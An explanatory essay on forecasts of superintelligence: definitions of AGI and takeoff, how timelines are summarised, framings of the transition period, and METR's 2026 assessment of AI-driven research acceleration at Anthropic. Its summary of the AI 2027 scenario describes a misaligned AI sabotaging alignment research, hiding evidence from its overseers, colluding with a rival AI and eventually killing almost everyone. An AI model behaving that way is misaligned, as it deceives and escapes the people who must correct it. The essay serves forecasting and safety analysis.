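# Timelines and decisive periods before superintelligent AI

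## What do superintelligence, timelines and takeoff mean?

Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several companies are trying. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, within five years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had by then said that the company was aiming for superintelligence.

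A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. Takeoff is the course and speed of progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The two are separate. Someone could expect human-level AI only in the 2040s and superintelligence a few months later, or human-level AI next year followed by decades of slow improvement.

### Why definitions differ

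Definitions of AGI vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, says in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it has more or less abandoned the term. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) still charts "AGI" forecasts, using the term for AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) mentions an article in *Nature* arguing that the best existing systems already qualify. A forecast that "AGI will arrive in 2030" could therefore refer to AI that matches a typical person or AI that matches the best specialists in every field.

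Definitions of superintelligence also differ. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because better tools make people more capable, and experts who could build and use a superintelligence would match it at any task. The AI Futures Project compares AI with individuals instead, so an AI might meet its definition and still be outperformed by an organisation the size of a research field. Both definitions exclude systems such as AlphaGo, which beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else.

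Small changes in wording can move forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every human occupation. The two dates should be close, since an occupation is a collection of tasks. The AI Futures Project, which reports both figures, adds that the answers also shifted depending on whether researchers were asked for the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. It doubts that most experts have thought much about the matter.

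Ord thinks the vague words are still useful. Hikers who climb a mountain into a cloud can't name the step at which they entered it, but they were right to rope themselves together beforehand. Exact tests can make a forecast depend on details that have little to do with why anyone wanted it. For example, if the milestone is AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on the hardest jobs near that threshold, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility.

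### Where AI progress comes from

Companies make better AI partly by using more computing power, or compute, to train it. According to Genewein and colleagues, the amount of compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and companies' spending on compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Together, these three factors give 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They warn that every factor is uncertain.

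Algorithms improve through experiments. A researcher thinks of a change, an engineer codes it, and the company uses compute to test whether it helps. Changes that work go into a later training run. Progress therefore depends on the number of researchers and engineers, on data, on the compute available for experiments, and on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. AI can do some of this work. But even if AI wrote all the code, experiments would still have to wait for chips, and each further gain in coding speed would matter less.

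### Good's argument

The idea that machines might take over their own improvement is much older than today's AI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, quote the passage, including Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's paper nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such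 a machine early.

"Unquestionably" is too strong a word for what follows from the premises. They show that improvement could continue without human designers, but not how fast. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last and take longer to design. Genewein and colleagues explain that AI's contributions to research would speed up progress, while the growing effort needed for each further advance would slow it down. They also point out that fast growth in finite systems usually flattens into an S-shaped curve.

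Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by this loop. Weak forms of recursive self-improvement don't require an ultraintelligent machine, and Genewein and colleagues think one is plausibly already under way, in AI that generates training data for its successors. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, though it still makes sense to speak of a point when it has clearly begun in earnest.

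Takeoff is the period that Good covered in only a phrase. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI that can do all AI research sometimes leads to superintelligence within months. In other runs, the intelligence explosion fizzles out, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until companies have more compute.

### The milestone ladder

AI that is good at AI research can drive the loop while remaining poor at much else, unlike Good's machine, which had to surpass people at everything. The AI Futures Project therefore forecasts a series of milestones that begins with skills useful inside an AI company. The table's coding test comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and its research test comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The other two come from the group's 2025 model.

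| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. |
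| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. |

With an Automated Coder, people still decide what to investigate. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the research taste to decide that too, so the company no longer needs human researchers. Neither milestone requires skill in law or medicine, and the AI Futures Project calls its conversion of AI research ability into general ability very rough.

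The last test in the table measures distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a population spreads around its average. If the best human at some task is four standard deviations above the median professional, a superintelligence is eight above the best human. That puts it twelve above the median, a level no one in any human population would reach by chance.

Two people who give different dates may be talking about different levels of AI capability. One could answer "2027" for superhuman AI research and the other "2029" for superintelligence, and they could fully agree. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, but they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

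Some dates refer to events rather than capabilities. Mowshowitz lists events that people may mean, including AI's first large effect on the physical world, an open takeover by AI, human extinction, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The point of no return could come well before anything visible happens. Even careful forecasters mix up these events when they look back. The AI Futures Project's history of AGI forecasts lists a median of 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, as of November 2020, but the statement behind that entry was about the point of no return.

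### A timeline is a spread of dates

An invented example shows why a single year describes a timeline badly. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence these chances:

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 10% | 43% |
| 2030 | 10% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 73% |
| 2036–2046 | 15% | 88% |
| 2047–2073 | 12% | 100% |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the running total of the probabilities passes 50%, making arrival by then as likely as not. The mean, which is the average of all the dates weighted by their probability, is about 2035 if every range is placed at its middle year. All three numbers describe the same forecast, in which 2027 is the most likely year even though the forecaster is 80% confident that it will pass without superintelligence.

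The mean, median and mode differ because the distribution has a long right tail. Superintelligence cannot arrive earlier than now, but an unforeseen obstacle could delay it for decades. The mean is very sensitive to that tail. If the forecaster moved the last 12% of the probability fifty years later, the mean would jump to about 2041 while the mode and median stayed the same. If the forecaster allowed any chance that superintelligence never comes, there would be no mean. A more useful summary gives the median and the dates by which the forecaster sees a 10% and a 90% chance of arrival, here 2027 and about 2051. Real forecasts have a long right tail too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives these figures for the Automated Coder. Lifland's 10% date was June 2027, his median was January 2030 and his 90% date was October 2070.

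A journalist could report the invented forecast under the headline "Expert predicts superintelligence in 2027". A year later a colleague could write "Expert delays superintelligence to 2030", this time using the median, although the forecaster had not changed any numbers. Something similar happened to *AI 2027*. The title year was the authors' mode when they published it in April 2025, and their medians were later. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, compared the old mode with the new model's output. That output was the date the model gives when every input takes its middle value, which can differ from the median of many simulated runs. The AI Futures Project objected to the comparison, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The newspapers were right that the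 forecast had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030, but they had compared two different kinds of estimate.

Ord says that when academics name a year, they may hope people will read it as a median, but that most people take it as the date from which they can complain that the event hasn't happened.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Many published timelines are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Genewein and colleagues leave legal and regulatory limits out of their projections. The AI Futures Project settled on its condition only in August 2026. Its forecasters admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had been unclear, because their documentation implied an allowance for non-technical delays while some of them had been assuming no such delays. They now forecast what will happen if development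 goes as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

It makes sense for these forecasts to leave out intervention by governments and companies, who read them when considering whether to slow AI down. A forecast that included their intervention would give a later date, which might persuade them that they don't need to intervene.

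The condition can change the dates a lot. If the invented forecaster's table assumes no slowdown, but the forecaster sees a 30% chance of one that would delay every date by five years, the overall median moves from 2030 to 2033. So a person who expects strict regulation may give a much later date than the AI Futures Project without disagreeing on anything technical.

A slowdown would also make a conditional forecast hard to score. If development was deliberately slowed and superintelligence has not arrived by the stated date, nobody can easily tell whether the forecaster was right. Forecasters can limit the problem by stating beforehand how large a slowdown would void the prediction.

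## How do writers describe the period before superintelligence?

While forecasters try to predict when superintelligence will arrive, other writers are more interested in the period before it, when AI is already changing what people can decide. A neutral name for this time is the transition period, but most of these writers prefer more dramatic names.

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that civilisations on many planets might enter once science lets them destroy themselves, and Ord (2020) applies the phrase to humanity today in *The Precipice*. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026) uses the term "crunch time", which AI safety researchers had already adopted for the last stretch before transformative AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" in his January 2026 essay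 *The Adolescence of Technology*. Anton Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* identifies that time as the passage from AGI to superintelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok in October 2026 that "the singularity is here", in a lecture printed as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*.

| Name | What opens it | What closes it | Length | What people can still do |
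|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of perils (Ord) | Nuclear weapons give humanity the power to destroy itself | Humanity makes itself safe or loses its long-term potential | Since the 1940s, and perhaps a few centuries more | Manage the risks and build institutions that prevent new ones |
| Crunch time (Häggström) | AI nears recursive self-improvement while safety research lags | An emergency stop, or probably disaster | Perhaps a year, on estimates he quotes | Stop almost immediately |
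| Technological adolescence (Amodei) | AI approaches the level of a "country of geniuses" | A safe adulthood, or "slavery and destruction" | Some years | Make AI safer, pass narrow laws, keep chips from autocracies |
| Most dangerous time (Leicht) | Businesses deploy AGI widely | Superintelligence | Years at least | Strengthen institutions beforehand, then make policy on superintelligence |
| Singularity (Clark) | AI greatly speeds up science | The definition he uses has no end point | Open | Use foresight and restraint |

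The writers disagree about what marks the boundary of this period. Ord, Häggström and Amodei use how dangerous the situation is, Leicht and Clark use what AI can do, and Mowshowitz partly uses how long human decisions will still matter.

### Periods defined by danger

Ord's period is the longest because AI is only one of its dangers. It began when nuclear weapons gave people the power to destroy humanity, and it continues because "humanity's wisdom has grown only falteringly, if at all". Superintelligence wouldn't necessarily end it, since engineered diseases or nuclear war could remain a threat. The period would end well if people became a society that no longer creates such risks, and badly if they suffered extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia. A good ending requires the danger to fall and stay low, and some philosophers doubt that it will.

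Ord gives an example of how much can depend on one person in such a period. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact with Moscow. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the flotilla's three other submarines, the consent of those two officers would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, and he refused.

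Häggström's crunch time is similar but far shorter. Ord worries that power is growing faster than wisdom, and Häggström worries that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In November 2025 he launched a newsletter called *Crunch Time for Humanity*. A year later METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Häggström concluded that people must "pull the emergency brakes pretty much immediately".

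The word "crunch" implies a deadline, which affects what work is worth doing. Research that needs ten years to produce results is of little use if superintelligence is a year away, but dropping it would be a serious mistake if superintelligence is twenty years away. Whether the word is apt therefore depends on whether the timeline it assumes is right.

Amodei also borrows from Sagan, taking his title from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". The danger he describes comes from what he calls powerful AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work alone on tasks for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed. He thought it could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

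Amodei imagines a country of 50 million AI geniuses appearing in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should fear. The geniuses might have hostile aims of their own. If they merely follow orders, terrorists could use them for mass killing, or a dictator or company could use them to seize power. Even a peaceful country of geniuses could cause mass unemployment and concentrate wealth, and the speed of change could itself be destabilising. The remedies also conflict. Building AI carefully takes time, which could let autocracies catch up, but the AI tools that democracies use against autocracies could also be used to oppress their own citizens.

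Most of these dangers begin when powerful AI arrives, and Amodei expects many of its social effects to take a few years longer. The adolescence he describes therefore covers time both before and after that arrival. In January 2026 he thought that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable", but later that year he himself proposed limits on its pace.

### Periods defined by what AI can do

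Leicht defines the period's start and end more clearly. It starts when AGI is in wide and disruptive use and ends when someone develops AI capable of superhuman planning, research and innovation. He compares governing this period to building a dam, because mistakes are hard to undo after the concrete sets. His example is the Vajont dam in Italy, where engineers under economic pressure disregarded early warnings and a disaster in 1963 killed about 2,000 people.

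Leicht worries that governments will make bad policy in a time of upheaval. AGI could put many white-collar employees out of work at once, and angry voters might support a crackdown on AI or welfare schemes that nobody can afford. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind and feel driven to attack before their rivals grow stronger. Legislators who struggled to understand social media would have to understand a much stranger technology. All this would happen just as governments became willing to take drastic measures.

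Leicht concludes that most detailed policy for superintelligence is premature, because until AGI is in use, few politicians will listen and few experts will know enough to advise them. He would rather prepare by planning for job losses, widening access to AI and bringing people who understand the technology into government. His advice depends on the period between AGI and superintelligence lasting years, and he says it does not suit those who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. If they are right, governments that wait for AGI to work out a policy may never have one.

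Clark thinks the period he describes has already begun. He relies on the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that "our models must be discarded" once the singularity arrives, which would happen when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Clark believes 2026 brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun, mainly because AI had started contributing to frontier science.

Vinge's condition is stricter than that. AI can make important discoveries while people still choose most of the questions and run most of the laboratories, so someone could accept all of Clark's examples and still say that the singularity lies ahead. Clark himself writes of its "early stages". The lecture's title, *Inside the Event Horizon*, refers to the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing returns. Taken literally, the title would mean that nothing is left to decide, yet Clark asked his audience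 of economists and policymakers for foresight and restraint. Clark and Amodei also help run a company that sells AI and benefits when people think AI is powerful. Clark acknowledges that he is helping to cause the events he describes.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues published a scenario that, unlike these descriptions, gives a sequence of events. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, its main Chinese competitor.

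"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which the AI agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. A company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest datacentres and concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work with AI achieves what would take a week and a half without it. China begins to merge its best AI researchers into a single project. At the end of the year AI is disrupting the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington.

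"AI 2027" describes its story before 2027 as much better grounded than the rest. From 2027, AI in the story has a large effect on its own development, and the authors thought events could move up to about five times faster or slower than they describe.

"AI 2027" describes a scenario in which Agent-2 triples the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Its developer, OpenBrain, finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, and doesn't release the model, but Chinese spies steal it in February. Agent-3, which arrives in March, is a superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times their normal speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, partly because experiments have to wait for compute.

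By June the multiplier is ten and most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add. In July the company announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3. The White House starts to plan for war, arms control and AI that escapes human control. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, and makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

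Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. It therefore aims to continue its research and gain influence, and treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. Researchers add random noise to Agent-4 and become suspicious when it gets better at some alignment work, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' warning to the press. The story splits into two branches when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is two months behind.

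In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and superintelligence arrives by December. Agent-5 gives such good advice that officials allow it more and more autonomy. American and Chinese AIs spend 2028 building robots and weapons, then negotiate a peace deal in 2029 that is secretly a bargain between the AIs. In mid-2030, the AI they jointly created kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

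In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the same committee instead votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate. The copies contradict one another when researchers question them separately, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the US president has its American rivals sell it most of their compute. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and remains under human control, specifically that of a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

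Superintelligence arrives only four months later in one ending than in the other. For the delay to make such a difference, researchers must be able to solve alignment in a few months with AI's help, and the authors concede that their assumptions here are optimistic. The scenario also gives OpenBrain a large enough lead to slow down and be cautious. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a variant of the story, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind.

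Kokotajlo and colleagues state that their scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible, then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending, and they hope that what they depict never happens. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe it as a plan to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

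By the scenario's dates, the period Leicht describes between AGI and superintelligence would last five to nine months, which is hardly enough time to pass an ordinary law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

### The point of no return

Mowshowitz lists six events that a timeline may refer to, and the race ending shows how far apart they could be.

| Endpoint | When it comes in the race ending |
|---|---|
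| AI reaches a particular capability | March 2027 for superhuman coding, December 2027 for superintelligence |
| AI has some impact on the physical world | Robot factories spread during 2028 |
| The point of no return passes | About the end of 2027 |
| AI takes over AI research, with humans out of the loop | About September 2027 |
| AI is visibly in charge | 2030 |
| Everyone is dead | 2030 |

In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, humans lose control more than two years before anyone can see that they have. December 2027 "was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future, but people are very optimistic at the time. The economy is booming, politics has become friendlier and everyone has new apps. Over the following months, people who had warned of disaster become the butt of jokes.

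People could still switch off the computers that month, so Agent-5 avoids an open coup. But it makes sure the committee never sees the evidence that would persuade it to act. Mowshowitz defines the point of no return by what human decisions can change "for practical purposes", and under that definition the power to switch off the computers matters little if people never see a reason to use it.

The point of no return could come before superintelligence exists. When the committee votes in October, Agent-4 is not yet a superintelligence, but it is already superhuman at AI research, which is enough for it to determine its successor's goals. The committee could still reverse its decision in November, but only if it learned what Agent-4 was doing, so the October vote is arguably the point of no return.

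An executive might secretly train an AI to be loyal to one person and have it build the same loyalty into every later system. Once those systems were running the army, other people's objections would make no difference. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", Kokotajlo and colleagues think the struggle over who controls the AIs would probably be settled in 2028, though outsiders might still not know the result in 2030.

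A more ordinary reason is that some decisions take a long time to carry out. Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in January 2029 if nobody intervenes, and that a treaty with inspections takes two years to set up, a national law takes one year, and a company can halt its own training run in a day. Work on the treaty must then start by January 2027 and work on the law by January 2028, while the company can wait until the final day. People lose their options one at a time, without any AI seizing anything. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the ability to change course will probably fade gradually, even though it is useful to speak of a single point.

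Superintelligence could also arrive well before the point of no return, because people can go on making decisions if they can control it. In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", Americans hold a mostly fair presidential election seven months after superintelligence appears, and the committee overseeing the AI still has to choose whether to share its power.

Nobody can observe the point of no return directly, as they can observe an AI passing a coding test. To know whether it has passed, one would have to know what would have happened if people had chosen differently, so it is a poor milestone for scoring forecasts. It is more useful for planning, where the uncertainty is a reason to leave a margin. Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point during 2027. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, as well as plans that depend on the crucial events happening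 in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later.

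## What evidence suggests that this period has begun?

The start of the transition period, unlike the point of no return, should leave observable signs. AI that speeds up its own development would be a strong sign, because people would then have less time for every later decision. For years most of the information about this came from AI companies, and outsiders could not verify it. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR, the evaluation group whose findings alarmed Häggström, access to a large amount of internal data.

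### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, records of AI use and the company's forecasts for a future model. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's AI for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

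Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if it has a clear goal and a computer or language model can grade the result. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said that neither 1.3 times nor three times the old rate would be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that some members of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

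The part of the case that METR could publish depends mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark would be of little use over such a long period, since early models fail almost all of its questions and later ones answer almost all of them correctly.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
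|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score, but not for doubts about which models to include or how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't establish that progress has doubled. METR also relied on evidence that it was not free to publish.

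Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that including Anthropic's newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models don't fit the view that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, though one could argue for that view from the public models alone.

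METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure, not the higher one, could be misleading. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period before late 2025, so its old rate may be a low baseline.

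Epoch AI found some evidence of acceleration beyond Anthropic, on three of the four measures it examined. Those three mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. The finding supports METR's claim about well-specified tasks but gives little reason to think AI is improving as fast at work that is hard to grade.

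METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October 2026, and that other factors played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then by that estimate Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

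AI was mostly helping people do research rather than doing it alone. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more ideas. METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

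METR's finding of a doubling surprised people who study the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The team's expectations therefore do not seem to explain the result.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals and included a table of them. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions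 made METR's work harder to check.

Readers can dispute the index because METR published its range of estimates, but they can't assess the guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. The finding that nothing obvious stands in the way of further acceleration is equally hard to check. Accepting a figure of about two therefore requires trusting METR's judgement, since the index alone is consistent with anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

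Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it was not entirely independent of Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making AI more capable and making it safer.

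Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about the result. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up. But in August, Anthropic had made the acceleration sound smaller than METR later found.

### Anthropic's August risk report

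In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The company also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the new code in its main products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had become 1.97 times as fast. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

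The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because of a promise Anthropic had made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what the company's AI can do. Under the policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if it is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already met it.

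METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the public first heard about it in November, from METR, an outside group.

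In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic claimed that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By autumn, METR thought that such a speedup was probably happening.

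### How much faster are researchers working?

Doubling the rate of overall progress would require a much larger increase in labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Cotra's derivation starts from the fact that progress comes from growth in training compute as well as better algorithms. AI did not speed up the growth in compute, so algorithms must have improved at more than twice their old rate for overall progress to double.

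The growth figures from Genewein and colleagues show why. They put growth in effective compute at 11.25-fold a year, with a factor of 3 from algorithms and 3.75 from compute. If progress doubles, each year brings two years' worth of growth, or about 127-fold (11.25 × 11.25). Compute still contributes only 3.75, so algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 34. At the old rate of threefold a year, that would have taken about 3.2 years. Algorithmic progress must therefore be about 3.2 times as fast as before, or 2.8 times if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

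Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and extra labour doesn't provide more of it. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb–Douglas production function, a formula that economists use when output depends on several inputs. With labour and experiment compute equally important, it is:

algorithmic progress = √labour × √compute

If compute stays the same, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. This assumes equal weights for labour and compute, but the result is not very sensitive to the weights. With weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which Greenblatt has suggested, the required labour uplift is about 3.5 to 7.4.

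Cotra then allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more compute. Anthropic's workforce is still growing at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at twice its former speed. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that labour uplift is now about ten, though it could be much higher or lower.

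Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Everyone would read, talk, code and think ten times faster, but experiments would take as long to run on the computers as before. This is different from having ten times as many employees, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person.

Each step of the calculation magnifies the one before, so uncertainty about overall progress becomes much greater uncertainty about labour uplift. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration and Genewein and colleagues' growth figures are right, overall progress 1.3 times as fast as before implies a labour uplift of about 2.3, and progress three times as fast implies about 20, both before accounting for diminishing returns. Both results are compatible with METR's assessment.

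The derivation also assumes that faster growth in benchmark scores reflects faster growth in effective compute. If Anthropic has become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index, scores could rise more than general ability. Labour uplift would then be smaller than Cotra's figure.

### What Anthropic's staff report

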